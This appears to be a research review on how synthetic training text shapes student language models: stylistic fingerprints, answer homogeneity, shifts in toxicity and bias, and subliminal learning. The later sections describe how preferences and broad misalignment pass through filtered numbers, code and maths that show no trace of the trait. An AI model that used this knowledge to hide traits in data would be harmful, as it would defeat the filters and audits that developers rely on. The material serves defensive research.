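Preference leakage can arise only if a student keeps some trace of its generator. Other researchers have looked for that trace directly, first in the generators' replies and then in the students trained on them. Students pick up the style of the replies very reliably. Training on generated text also changes their social bias and toxicity, but much less predictably.

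### Recognising a model by its replies

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to the instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They collected 11,000 replies from each, trained a classifier on 10,000 of them to identify which model wrote a reply, and tested it on the rest. It was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. It also worked on other kinds of prompt, identifying the source of 92.4% of replies to real users' questions from WildChat.

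To find out where this fingerprint lies, the team altered the replies and trained a new classifier on each altered set.

| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original replies | 96.3% |
| Replies limited by the prompt to one paragraph of 100 words | 93.0% |
| Replies written in plain text, without lists or bold type | 91.4% |
| Replies translated into Chinese | 92.7% |
| Replies paraphrased by GPT-4o mini | 92.2% |
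| Replies with their words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting marks only, with all the words blanked out | 77.7% |
| Replies summarised in one paragraph | 57.5% |

Word choice alone is nearly enough to identify a model, and formatting alone is a strong clue, so removing one still leaves the other. A developer who strips the lists and bold type from a dataset, or has another model paraphrase it, will probably not hide which model wrote it. This redundancy may also explain why paraphrasing didn't help in the leakage study.

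Much of what distinguishes one model's text from another's comes from post-training, particularly the formatting. A classifier could tell the base versions of the four models apart with 87.3% accuracy from their full text, but with only 38.5% accuracy from their formatting. Llama and Qwen were the hardest pair of base models to separate, at 81.7% accuracy, which rose to 97.8% for their instruct versions.

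Many of the distinctive phrases are ordinary transitions. Among the larger commercial models that Sun and colleagues also tested, GPT-4o often used "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred "according to" and "based on". These phrases are not faults in a single reply, but a student trained on thousands of replies that contain them is likely to learn them.

### Similar answers to open questions

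Models with recognisably different wording can still produce the same ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended questions based on what people had asked ChatGPT, such as a request for a metaphor involving time or a motto for a social media page. They collected 50 answers to each question from more than 70 models, at a temperature of 1.0. They then used an embedding model to turn each answer into a vector representing its meaning, and measured the cosine similarity between vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

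Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's answers had an average similarity above 0.8 on 71 of the 100 questions. The count was also 71 for Gemma 2 9B, 66 for Qwen2.5 7B and 82 for the newer Qwen3 8B. Very small models repeated themselves less, with a count of 39 for Llama 3.2 1B, but incoherent answers would also lower the similarity.

Replacing the generator changes the answers only modestly. Two answers from Llama 3.1 8B to the same question had an average similarity of 0.81. The average similarity between a Llama answer and another model's answer was 0.73 for Gemma 2 9B, 0.74 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.75 for GPT-4o.

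These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two sensible answers to the same question would be anyway. Jiang and colleagues mention that answers to unrelated questions score 0.1 to 0.2, but call this a reference for the scale and not a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, built a stricter comparison from the replies of 43 of the original models. They looked only at pairs of answers to the same question that used different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

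A similarity of 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers share an idea. Some sameness remains after allowing for this, since the original same-question pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Counting ideas directly also shows heavy repetition in the metaphor example. A language model labelled what each answer compared time to, and 90.2% of the 2,150 answers from the 43 models used a river. Among 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, the share was 80.5%. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so most requests should produce more variety.

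Neither study has a human baseline. The river is among the oldest metaphors for time, and people might choose it nearly as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Models can share ideas and still have individual traits. In *Machine individuality* (2026), ten models rated words on a series of scales. Judgments the models shared accounted for 32.1% of the variation in the ratings, more than any other source, but each model also differed from the consensus in its own consistent way. A developer who changes generators can expect a different style but largely the same content.

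### How style reaches the student

To test what students inherit from their training text, Sun and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same dialogues, a ChatGPT-generated collection called UltraChat. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Two student models were trained from the same Qwen2.5 7B base model, one on replies from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the other on replies from Gemma 2 9B. A classifier could tell the two students apart 98.9% of the time. The training text evidently influenced the students' style far more than the base model did.

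The second experiment shows that the students differed from each other, but not that each one resembled its own generator. A stricter test would train the classifier on the two generators' replies and apply it to the students' replies. Still, the first experiment and the preference leakage that Li and colleagues found both make the resemblance likely.

The same kind of classifier offers a rough way to check whether a model was trained on another model's text without disclosure. Sun and colleagues trained the classifier with one commercial model left out, then had it assign that model's replies to the remaining ones. It attributed 82.8% of Grok 2's replies to ChatGPT, along with most of Claude's and Gemini's. Training on ChatGPT's text could explain this, but the classifier has to pick one of the remaining models, and ChatGPT may just have the most typical style.

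### One round of training with neutral prompts

Style is easy to measure because every reply has one. Stereotypes and toxicity seldom appear in answers to everyday requests. *LLM See, LLM Do* (Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on such answers still changes a student's stereotypes and toxicity. It used the 52,000 prompts of Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions not designed to elicit bias or abuse.

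Llama 2 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, a considerably larger model, each answered all the prompts. Three students, Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mixtral, then trained on each set of answers for a single pass. Two of the six pairings were therefore cases of a model that trained on its own text. The team compared each student with the same model before training, on measures that include these four:

- Length is the average number of tokens in replies to 100 separate test prompts, with a limit of 512.
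- Vocabulary is a score called MTLD, which is higher when a reply repeats fewer words.
- Toxicity is the share of 300 deliberately provocative prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.
- Disability bias comes from BBQ, a set of questions about people in situations where the text doesn't give enough information to answer. The score runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means that the model's guesses don't lean towards or against the stereotype.

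| Student | Source of the training text | Length | Vocabulary | Toxicity | Disability bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | (before training) | 197 | 56.4 | 79.7% | 5.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | Itself | 191 | 63.5 | 69.0% | 5.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | Mixtral | 330 | 55.8 | 88.7% | 2.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | (before training) | 199 | 55.2 | 72.3% | 7.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 7B | 257 | 62.4 | 91.7% | 13.9 |
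| Llama 2 13B | Mixtral | 285 | 58.7 | 93.3% | 10.9 |
| Mixtral | (before training) | 148 | 55.5 | 69.7% | 10.8 |
| Mixtral | Llama 2 7B | 346 | 56.2 | 99.3% | 10.0 |
| Mixtral | Itself | 134 | 64.4 | 80.7% | 13.2 |

Mixtral's replies more than doubled in length after it trained on Llama 2 7B's text. Llama 2 7B's replies grew by 68% after it trained on Mixtral's text, according to figures from Shimabucoro and colleagues, who describe this increase as a doubling too. In both cases the student wrote far longer replies than either model had before. Long training replies can't fully explain this, because the same Mixtral text that lengthened Llama 2 7B's replies made Mixtral's own slightly shorter. Perhaps a student is worse at learning when to stop if the training text is unlike its own.

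Toxicity rose in five of the six pairings. The largest increase was in Mixtral, from 69.7% to 99.3% (just over 40% in relative terms), well above the generator's 79.7%. Shimabucoro and colleagues point to earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety training. If that is the cause, the student didn't inherit its toxicity from the generator, and human-written answers might have had the same effect. The experiment included no students trained on human answers to the same prompts, so it can't show whether the increase came from the generator or from fine-tuning itself.

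General ability changed little for the Llama students, but Mixtral's average on seven reasoning and common-sense tests fell from 70.2 to 65.6 after training on the weaker model's text.

### Why the generator's bias does not predict the student's

Llama 2 7B, the generator, had a disability-bias score of 5.7. Training on the same 52,000 answers from this model left its own score almost unchanged, lowered Mixtral's from 10.8 to 10.0, and raised Llama 2 13B's from 7.7 to 13.9. Since all three students learned from the same answers, the result must depend on the student as well as the generator's score, and perhaps on how the student's text differs from the generator's.

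A student's bias does not always move toward its generator's. Llama 2 13B became more biased after learning from a model less biased than itself. Llama 2 7B became less biased after learning from Mixtral, which had a higher bias score. Its disability bias fell from 5.7 to 2.2, and its gender bias fell from 7.0 to 3.5, although Mixtral's gender bias was 10.1.

BBQ covers six kinds of bias here, which gives 24 comparisons across the four pairings of different models. By the published scores, the student's score moved closer to its generator's in 16 of them and further away in eight. The generator's scores are therefore only a weak guide to the student's. Mixtral's total across the six kinds of bias fell by 36% after training on Llama 2 7B's text, a much better result than the same pairing had on toxicity.

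The striking rise in Llama 2 13B's disability bias calls for some caution, because the published scores have no margins of error and a second test showed a decrease. That test, CrowS-Pairs, checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a similar one about another group. A score of 50 would mean no preference, and the same student's disability score fell from 87.7 to 86.0. The two tests measure different things, so both results could be right, and a developer who ran only one would have incomplete evidence about the student's bias.

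Models that trained on their own text changed less in length and, on the whole, in toxicity. There is a mathematical reason to expect small changes. If a model with parameters $\theta$ samples replies $y$ to a prompt $x$ from its own distribution $p_\theta$, the average push that SFT gives to its parameters is initially zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=0$$

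When a model trains on its own output, its common replies appear in the data about as often as it would write them, so the updates cancel out. In practice, generation settings that favour likely tokens, length limits and the finite number of samples all disturb this balance. In the experiment, self-training changed vocabulary more than most other pairings did, and Mixtral's age bias rose from 24.9 to 32.0, the largest increase in age bias in the study. Researchers who train a model on its own output should still test it afterwards.

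All three models in this experiment date from 2023. Sun and colleagues extended the result on style to Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, but didn't measure bias or toxicity. The Llama 2 figures shouldn't be applied to a newer generator, whose safety training and formatting habits differ. But even if those figures are atypical, one case in which the same text affects different students differently is enough to show that the effects can't be predicted from the generator alone.

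### Students that later serve as judges

A student's training text also affects how it judges other models, if it is later used for that. Shimabucoro and colleagues had the trained models choose between pairs of answers to AlpacaEval questions and compared their choices with those of human annotators. After training on Llama 2 7B's text, Mixtral agreed with the annotators 57.4% of the time, down from 67.3%. After training on Mixtral's text, Llama 2 7B improved from 51.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, to 56.5%.

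Training also increased both students' preference for answers from their generator's family. Mixtral's preference for answers from Llama-based models rose by 4.4 percentage points, and Llama 2 7B's preference for Mixtral-based answers rose by 2.3. Training on a generator's text can therefore bring back some of the favouritism that using a judge from another family is meant to avoid. These shifts were modest, and a student's preferences still depended more on its base model than on its training text. Part of the drop in Mixtral's agreement with people may be due to its lower general ability after this training rather than to preferences acquired from Llama.

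### Choosing among several replies

If an unwanted trait varies from one reply to the next, a developer can generate several replies to each prompt and train only on the best. Shimabucoro and colleagues tested this with either ten candidates from Llama 2 7B or one from each of five models, scoring each candidate on one property. As a control, they trained other students on a randomly chosen candidate for each prompt. Toxicity in this table is the average score, from 0 to 100, of the worst of 25 continuations.

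| Property and candidates | Student | Before training | Random candidate | Selected candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary, one generator | Llama 2 7B | 56.4 | 63.1 | 72.9 |
| Vocabulary, one generator | Mixtral | 55.5 | 67.7 | 79.4 |
| Vocabulary, five generators | Llama 2 7B | 56.4 | 53.8 | 60.9 |
| Vocabulary, five generators | Mixtral | 55.5 | 55.9 | 64.2 |
| Toxicity, one generator | Llama 2 7B | 71.7 | 68.1 | 50.7 |
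| Toxicity, one generator | Mixtral | 65.2 | 70.3 | 43.2 |
| Toxicity, five generators | Llama 2 7B | 71.7 | 70.5 | 42.7 |
| Toxicity, five generators | Mixtral | 65.2 | 72.6 | 42.5 |

Selection worked in every row, and the random control shows that the gain did not come from further training alone. Candidates from a single 7B model were enough. But the method can fail on other properties. A Llama student trained on the longest of five generators' replies wrote shorter replies than one trained on random candidates (326 tokens against 344).

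The toxicity result needs two qualifications. The team couldn't use the neutral Alpaca prompts, so they trained on about 51,000 prompts, a fifth of which were fairly toxic. Perspective, an automatic scorer, was used both to select the training replies and to measure the finished students, so the students may have partly learned to score well on Perspective. One published example of an improved reply is a refusal to use profanity. This kind of filter could make a student refuse more often, so a developer should also check its replies to harmless requests.

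Social bias is harder to filter in this way. A program can compute the length or toxicity of any reply, but the bias tests use specially written questions, so an ordinary answer about cooking has no disability-bias score. Shimabucoro and colleagues also warn that selecting for one property could change others that they didn't monitor.

A reward model can also select the answers, with some loss of variety. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open questions, and found that reward models and AI judges agreed less with people when the answers were about equally good. They warn that training on such scores can overvalue one answer where people would accept several. A filter that repeatedly keeps the same type of answer would make the training data more uniform without really improving its quality.

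### Mixing generators

*Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* (Havrilla, Dai and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the quality of training data mainly helps a student on inputs like those in the data, while variety mainly helps it on unfamiliar ones. It also finds that improving one often reduces the other.

Using several generators is an obvious way to get more variety. Its benefit depends on how different the generators are. Suppose $K$ generators supply equal shares of the answers to a question, with an average similarity of $s_w$ between two answers from the same model and $s_b$ between answers from different models. In a large collection, a random pair comes from the same model with probability $1/K$, so the average similarity of the mixture is

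$$s_{\text{mix}}=\frac{1}{K}s_w+\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)s_b$$

With $s_w=0.81$ and $s_b=0.74$, which are close to the values for Llama 3.1 8B and other small models, two generators lower the similarity to 0.775 and five lower it to 0.754. Most of the reduction comes from the first few generators, and adding more from the same group can't lower the similarity below 0.74 because their outputs share ideas.

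Getting past that limit requires giving the generators different instructions. In a study of YouTube comments, Tripto and colleagues grouped the human comments on each video into "aspects", such as technical comparison or short humorous reactions, and assigned one aspect to each of up to about 15 models. Combining several models with assigned aspects produced comments that were closer to the human ones in meaning, language and tone, but still less varied. In the main experiment, the aspects came from human comments, so the method partly relied on the variety it was meant to reproduce. The team also tried aspects that a model proposed from the video's content, as a developer without human examples would have to do.

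For conversation, the equivalent might be to give each generator different topics, purposes or attitudes. The vocabulary results of Shimabucoro and colleagues suggest that pooling replies alone isn't enough. Students trained on random replies from five generators had about the same vocabulary scores as before training, although those scores measure variety within a reply, not between replies.

### Temperature, rewording and personas

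Raising the temperature is the easiest remedy, but it has little effect. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of five temperatures, from 0 to 1, was used to generate a reply from Llama 3.1 8B. The classifier was right 37.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so the model's style at a temperature of 1 is much the same as at 0.

Jiang and colleagues raised the temperature to 2.0 and used min-p sampling, which excludes tokens much less likely than the most likely one. The share of similarities above 0.8 was still 61.2%, compared with 79% at the ordinary settings. Schaeffer and colleagues object that this result is weak evidence about other remedies, because a reanalysis of the human ratings that min-p's developers had collected found no gain in variety over standard sampling.

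Rewording a question without changing its meaning also does little to vary the answers. Jiang and colleagues wrote four paraphrases of each of 30 questions and found that answers to different versions had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.82 for answers to the same version.

Explicitly asking for something unusual has a larger effect. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on twelve topics, using five variations of the basic prompt. In one variation they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and in another they told it to consider what most language models would write and then do something else. With these two prompts, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The poet persona also nearly tripled a measure of how many independent directions the answers' vectors spread in.

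But the average number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which wasn't statistically significant. The share of answers with no classifiable idea roughly doubled, from 20% to around 40%, so the true count could be higher or lower. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't assess whether the unusual metaphors were good. This matters for training data because a student would learn the strained metaphors too.

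Personas have a similar weakness in other tasks. *BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write school maths problems. Giving it a different persona each time lowered the average similarity from 0.43 to 0.31, but most of the new variety was in incidental details rather than the mathematics. Asking for several items in a single reply also lowered similarity, to 0.35 for maths problems and from 0.57 to 0.36 for emails. *BARE* used GPT-4o for these tests because Llama models often strayed from the task when given such prompts. An 8B model may have at least as much trouble.

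### Drafting with a base model

Post-training makes replies more uniform, so a base model should produce more varied text. Zhu and colleagues confirmed this with the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 70B. The base model's maths problems had an average similarity of 0.31, compared with 0.42 for the instruct model's, even though the instruct model ran at a higher temperature. When each model wrote 500 messages for a collection of 20 online discussion groups, the base model's messages covered 19 of the groups, while the instruct model's covered only about two-thirds of the 20.

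The base model also made more mistakes, so the team combined the two in a method called Base-Refine, or BARE:

1. The base model sees three examples and continues with a new one. It receives no complicated instructions, which base models follow poorly.
2. The instruct model receives each draft separately. It keeps the basic idea but corrects errors and makes the text more realistic.

In one published example, the base model wrote an ambiguous maths problem and answered it wrongly. The instruct model clarified the question and corrected the reasoning.

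The team generated 1,000 maths problems with each method, trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on them, and tested it on 500 GSM8K questions.

| Generator of the training problems | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B base | 22.4% |
| Base drafts refined by Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o | 22.4% |
| Base drafts refined by GPT-4o | 35.8% |

With 500 test questions, each result has a margin of error of three to four percentage points, so the advantage of the raw base text over the instruct text is uncertain. The advantage of refinement is clear, and it held for both refiners, which makes it less likely that the result depends on one model's habits.

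An 8B base model makes more errors than a 70B one, and an 8B instruct model is less likely to notice them when it refines the text. A refiner also finds it harder to tell whether a conversation is plausible than to check a maths answer. However, instruct models write user turns badly, and a base model might write more natural ones if the refiner left them alone.

The instruct model also sets the final wording and formatting when it refines the drafts. Base drafts may supply different ideas, but every reply in the student's training data would still have the instruct model's style. BARE therefore helps with repetitive content, but a developer who wants to avoid a particular model's style would need a different refiner or human-written replies.

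## Traits passed on through text that does not mention them

A developer can measure the length, style and toxicity of training text before a student learns from it, but some traits pass to the student without leaving anything in the text that a reader or a filter could find. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a student trained only on lists of numbers can come to prefer owls if the model that generated the numbers preferred owls. Maiya and colleagues hoped to exploit subliminal learning when they had a student write its own character-training data.

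### From a favourite animal to a list of numbers

The main experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers give a generator a trait, either by fine-tuning or with a system prompt that declares, for example, a love of owls.
2. They ask the generator to continue lists of numbers. The requests don't mention animals.
3. A program discards every answer that isn't a correctly formatted list of numbers, which removes any explicit reference to the trait.
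4. The researchers train a student on the remaining requests and answers. The student starts as a copy of the model from which they made the generator, and it never sees the system prompt.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, using many different wordings.

With GPT-4.1 models, a student trained on number lists from a generator with a favourite animal or tree named that favourite more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A control student, trained on numbers from a generator with no favourite, gave the same answer 12% of the time. The control matters because training on thousands of number lists could by itself change how a model answers questions about animals.

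Preferences also passed through code. Misalignment, a broad tendency to give harmful answers, passed through numbers even after the team removed those with bad associations, such as 666. It also passed through step-by-step solutions to maths problems, although the team kept only solutions that were correct and looked harmless. Students trained on solutions from aligned generators did not become misaligned.

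Cloud and colleagues looked for hints of the trait that their filters had missed. They read many examples and asked language models to identify the trait, with and without examples to learn from, but neither method detected it reliably. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano also did not pass the trait to a Qwen2.5 student, which suggests that they contained patterns specific to one model rather than a disguised message about owls. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a model). The version published in Nature in April 2026, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, therefore limits its claim to cases where the base models are the same or "behaviourally matched".

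### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a generator and a student start with the same parameters, one sufficiently small training step on the generator's outputs moves the student towards the generator, whatever the inputs are about.

The reasoning is easiest to follow with squared error as the measure of imitation. Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the output of a network with parameters $\theta$ on input $x$. Both models start at $\theta_0$. The generator then takes a small step $\varepsilon\Delta$ that gives it the trait, where $\Delta=-\nabla L(\theta_0)$ and $L$ is a loss that is low when the trait is present. If $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters at $\theta_0$, the generator's output changes by about $\varepsilon J(x)\Delta$. A student that takes one step towards those outputs, with learning rate $\eta$, changes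 its parameters by

$$\delta=\eta\,\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^\top J(x)\big]\Delta ,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\cdot\delta=\eta\,\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert J(x)\Delta\rVert^2\ \ge 0 .$$

The dot product of the student's and generator's steps, $\Delta\cdot\delta$, can't be negative. The trait loss $L$ changes by about $-\Delta\cdot\delta$, so it falls unless the generator's step had no effect on the outputs used for training.

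A toy model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, which both start at zero. Its liking for owls is $a$, and the number it writes is $a+b$. Training the generator to like owls raises $a$ to 0.1, so it writes 0.1. A student that starts from the same model and learns to copy this number raises both $a$ and $b$, so it likes owls a little more without seeing a question about them. If the student wrote $b-a$ instead, copying the number would lower $a$ and make it like owls less. A pattern that carries a trait between copies of one model can therefore have no effect, or a different effect, on a model with different internal connections.

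The theorem covers less than the experiments do. It applies to one small training step, whereas real student models take thousands. It also assumes that the generator got its trait through training, so it doesn't cover a trait given by a system prompt, which leaves the parameters unchanged. It allows any choice of inputs but doesn't cover filtering of the outputs.

### What follows for a Llama 3 8B student

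A student built on the Llama 3 8B base model and trained on text from Llama 3 8B Instruct meets the theorem's main condition, because Meta made the Instruct model from that base model. Here $\Delta$ is everything Meta's post-training changed. The theorem suggests that the Instruct model's text, on any subject, may pull the student towards the Instruct model even in behaviour the text never shows. For example, a student trained only on cooking questions might also move towards the Instruct model's way of answering political questions.

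Much of this is what the developer wants, since the aim is usually to reproduce an assistant. The experiments don't show how much else the student acquires. Their generators were deliberately given one strong trait, while an ordinary generator has only its normal habits. None of the studies discussed here trained a base model on ordinary text from its own instruct version and then looked for hidden traits. Post-training is also a very large step, so the theorem is only a rough guide.

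If the student starts from the instruct model itself, the two models have no differences to pass on. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) trained five instruct models on their own ordinary text and found almost no average change in which animals the models named as favourites. Individual preferences fluctuated during training, mostly for animals that a model already named often, but in no consistent direction.

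The risk is more concrete when the developer adds a trait. A pipeline closely resembles the owl experiment if it puts a persona in the generator's system prompt and deletes the prompt before training, or if it uses a generator that somebody else has fine-tuned for another purpose.

### Tests on small open models

Yanagisawa and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B Instruct itself. Each model was given a favourite animal in its system prompt and wrote number lists and step-by-step maths solutions. A copy of the same model, the student, then trained on them. The table shows the change in the probability that the student starts its answer with the favourite animal, averaged over 12 animals for numbers and eight for maths.

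| Change in percentage points | Numbers, no favourite | Numbers, favourite animal | Maths, no favourite | Maths, favourite animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.0 | +0.8 | 0.0 | +0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | +1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 0.0 | +3.4 | −0.8 | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.0 | +9.1 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 0.0 | +2.2 | 0.0 | +13.3 |

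Yanagisawa and colleagues describe Llama 3 8B as the least susceptible overall. Its response to numbers was small but very consistent, since none of the 12 animals became less likely. The Qwen averages are larger, but they combine big increases and decreases. In Qwen2.5 3B, eagles gained 51 points and elephants lost 21.

The maths result for Llama 3 8B is less certain because few of its solutions passed the filters. Its students trained on 77 to 269 examples, whereas every Qwen student had 1,024. More data might have produced a larger effect. But a Gemma student gained 20 points for ravens from only 88 examples, so the small training sets are probably not the only reason the effect wasn't larger.

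The evidence for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is mixed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) found almost no effect for cats, eagles and wolves. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) tested 16 animals and found that the model learned some but not others. The results are compatible if the first study's three animals happen to be ones this model learns poorly.

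Blank and colleagues also ran the test that comes closest to ordinary training dialogue. They told Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to love tigers and had it paraphrase the Alpaca dataset without changing the meaning. They then removed direct and subtle references to tigers, but a student model trained on the paraphrases still preferred tigers. The filter may have missed a few hints, since these are harder to rule out in prose than in numbers. For a developer, the result is much the same either way, because careful filtering didn't stop the student from picking up the trait.

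van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5 7B, found it weaker in Gemma 3 4B, and saw almost none in Ministral 8B. It wasn't limited to animals. Qwen students trained on numbers from a generator told to love Donald Trump named him as their favourite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Lists of chess moves also carried preferences, though less strongly than numbers.

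There is less evidence on safety-related traits for small models. Yanagisawa and colleagues tried to pass on misalignment in five such models and could not do so reliably in any of them.

### Whether the effect depends on low-rank training

Most of these experiments trained the student with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap method that freezes the original weights $W_0$ and learns a small correction:

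$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices, the rank $r$ limits how complex the correction can be, and $\alpha$ scales it. Nief and colleagues found that the effect in Qwen2.5 7B rose and then fell as the rank increased. The preference for cats peaked at 39% at rank 8 and dropped to about 1% at rank 256, while the preference for eagles peaked at 72% at rank 128. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. They conclude that the effect is an artefact of LoRA.

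The transfer of a trait also depends on context. A student trained with Qwen's default system prompt named wolves in 50% of its answers when that prompt was present, but in only 13% when the prompt was empty. The untrained model's rate was 9%. When the researchers switched on the learned correction only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, most of the effect returned. In students trained with an empty system prompt, the markers of the chat template had the same role. Developers normally train and use a chat model with the same template, so this dependence on context offers little protection when the training data is synthetic dialogue.

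Blank and colleagues also saw no effect with full fine-tuning in Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B or OLMo 3 7B. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find it with full fine-tuning in the base model Pythia-160M, so the effect does not require LoRA. Full fine-tuning probably lowers the risk for an 8B student, but finding no effect with a few training settings doesn't rule it out with others.

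Researchers also disagree about whether transfer depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Blank and colleagues found that traits transferred only with an adaptive method such as Adam, not with plain gradient descent. Nief and colleagues did get transfer with plain gradient descent, as did Tang and colleagues, though Tang's team needed a much higher learning rate. Blank and colleagues tried to reproduce such a result and failed.

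### Copying a direction inside the model

Blank and colleagues propose that the student copies a steering vector, a direction that changes a model's behaviour when researchers add it to the model's internal activations. If $h(s,x)$ is the activation for system prompt $s$ and request $x$, the generator's vector is the average shift that the trait prompt causes:

$$v=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h(s_{\text{trait}},x)-h(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\big]$$

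They tested the idea by intervening on both models. Removing $v$ from a generator that still had its cat prompt stopped its numbers from passing on the preference, and adding $v$ to the generator without the prompt made its numbers pass it on. In the trained student, undoing the change along the corresponding direction removed more than half of the acquired behaviour.

This account also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals in Qwen2.5 7B, the more an animal's vector changed the model's answers, the better students generally learned that animal (a rank correlation of 0.75). The vectors for four animals had no effect, and students didn't learn those animals.

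Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, accept only part of this. In their experiments, students imitated a steering vector if the researchers had steered the generator with one, but not if they had prompted it. This conflicts with Blank and colleagues' main experiments, which used prompted generators. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) offers an intermediate account, in which a slight bias in the generator's sampled text adds up over training to a drift along the trait's direction. Blank and colleagues say that a single vector doesn't explain the whole effect, so the disagreement may be partly about how much it explains.

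### When one trait produces another

A student may also acquire a trait related to the generator's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave each generator one of 30 favourite colours, cities or animals and measured how much the probability of each of the 30 answers changed in the student. In one case, a generator that favoured emerald raised the student's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald". The experiments covered five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

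In 75.3% of cases, at least one other answer gained more than the generator's own trait. With 30 answers and purely random gains, this would happen about 97% of the time, so the generator's trait did have an advantage. There is better evidence that related answers also gain. In all 30 experimental conditions, answers from the same group as the generator's trait, such as similar hues or cities in one region, gained more on average than answers from other groups. A developer who tests a student only for its generator's exact trait could therefore miss a related change.

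### What filtering can achieve

Content filters are still worth using, because much of what a student inherits is visible in the text, but they can't guarantee that a trait is gone. In the experiments by van der Weijden and colleagues, a simple classifier that tried to separate numbers written with and without a preference scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. When they restricted the lists to single digits, which left less room for a hidden pattern, transfer generally became stronger.

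Scrambling the text may not stop it from passing on a trait. Tang and colleagues replaced each number in the generator's lists with a random one, keeping only how often each number appeared. In Pythia-160M, these lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect. In 1-billion-parameter OLMo models they produced only 5% to 36%, and earlier work on larger instruct models found that shuffling removed most of the effect. How much of the effect comes from number frequencies alone evidently varies from model to model.

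Yanagisawa and colleagues report that paraphrasing didn't reliably help, but they reworded only the requests, not the generator's answers. Their own remedy changes the training instead of the data. It penalises the student when its predictions move away from those of the starting model. The penalty stays at full strength for the first third of training and is then reduced to zero. Across the five models, the average gain for the target animal fell from 3.0 to 0.2 points with numbers and from 3.3 to 0.9 with maths. Accuracy on GSM8K still improved by 22 points, compared with 23 without the penalty.

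The trade-off was worse for Llama 3 8B, which lost 7 points of its maths improvement to remove an effect of less than one point. The method also suits an instruct student better than a base one, because a base model has to move far from its starting point to become an assistant, and the penalty would presumably slow that down.

### Using a generator from another family

Changing the generator is simpler, and it works well when the training data consists of numbers. Blank and colleagues found no transfer in either direction between Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 3 7B. Changing only the model size within a family also worked. Numbers from a Qwen2.5 7B model with a preference for cats raised that preference by 66 points in a student made from the same model, but by less than one point in students made from the 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 14B versions. By analogy, Llama 3 70B Instruct should be a safer source for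 a Llama 3 8B student than Llama 3 8B Instruct, although nobody in these studies tested that pair.

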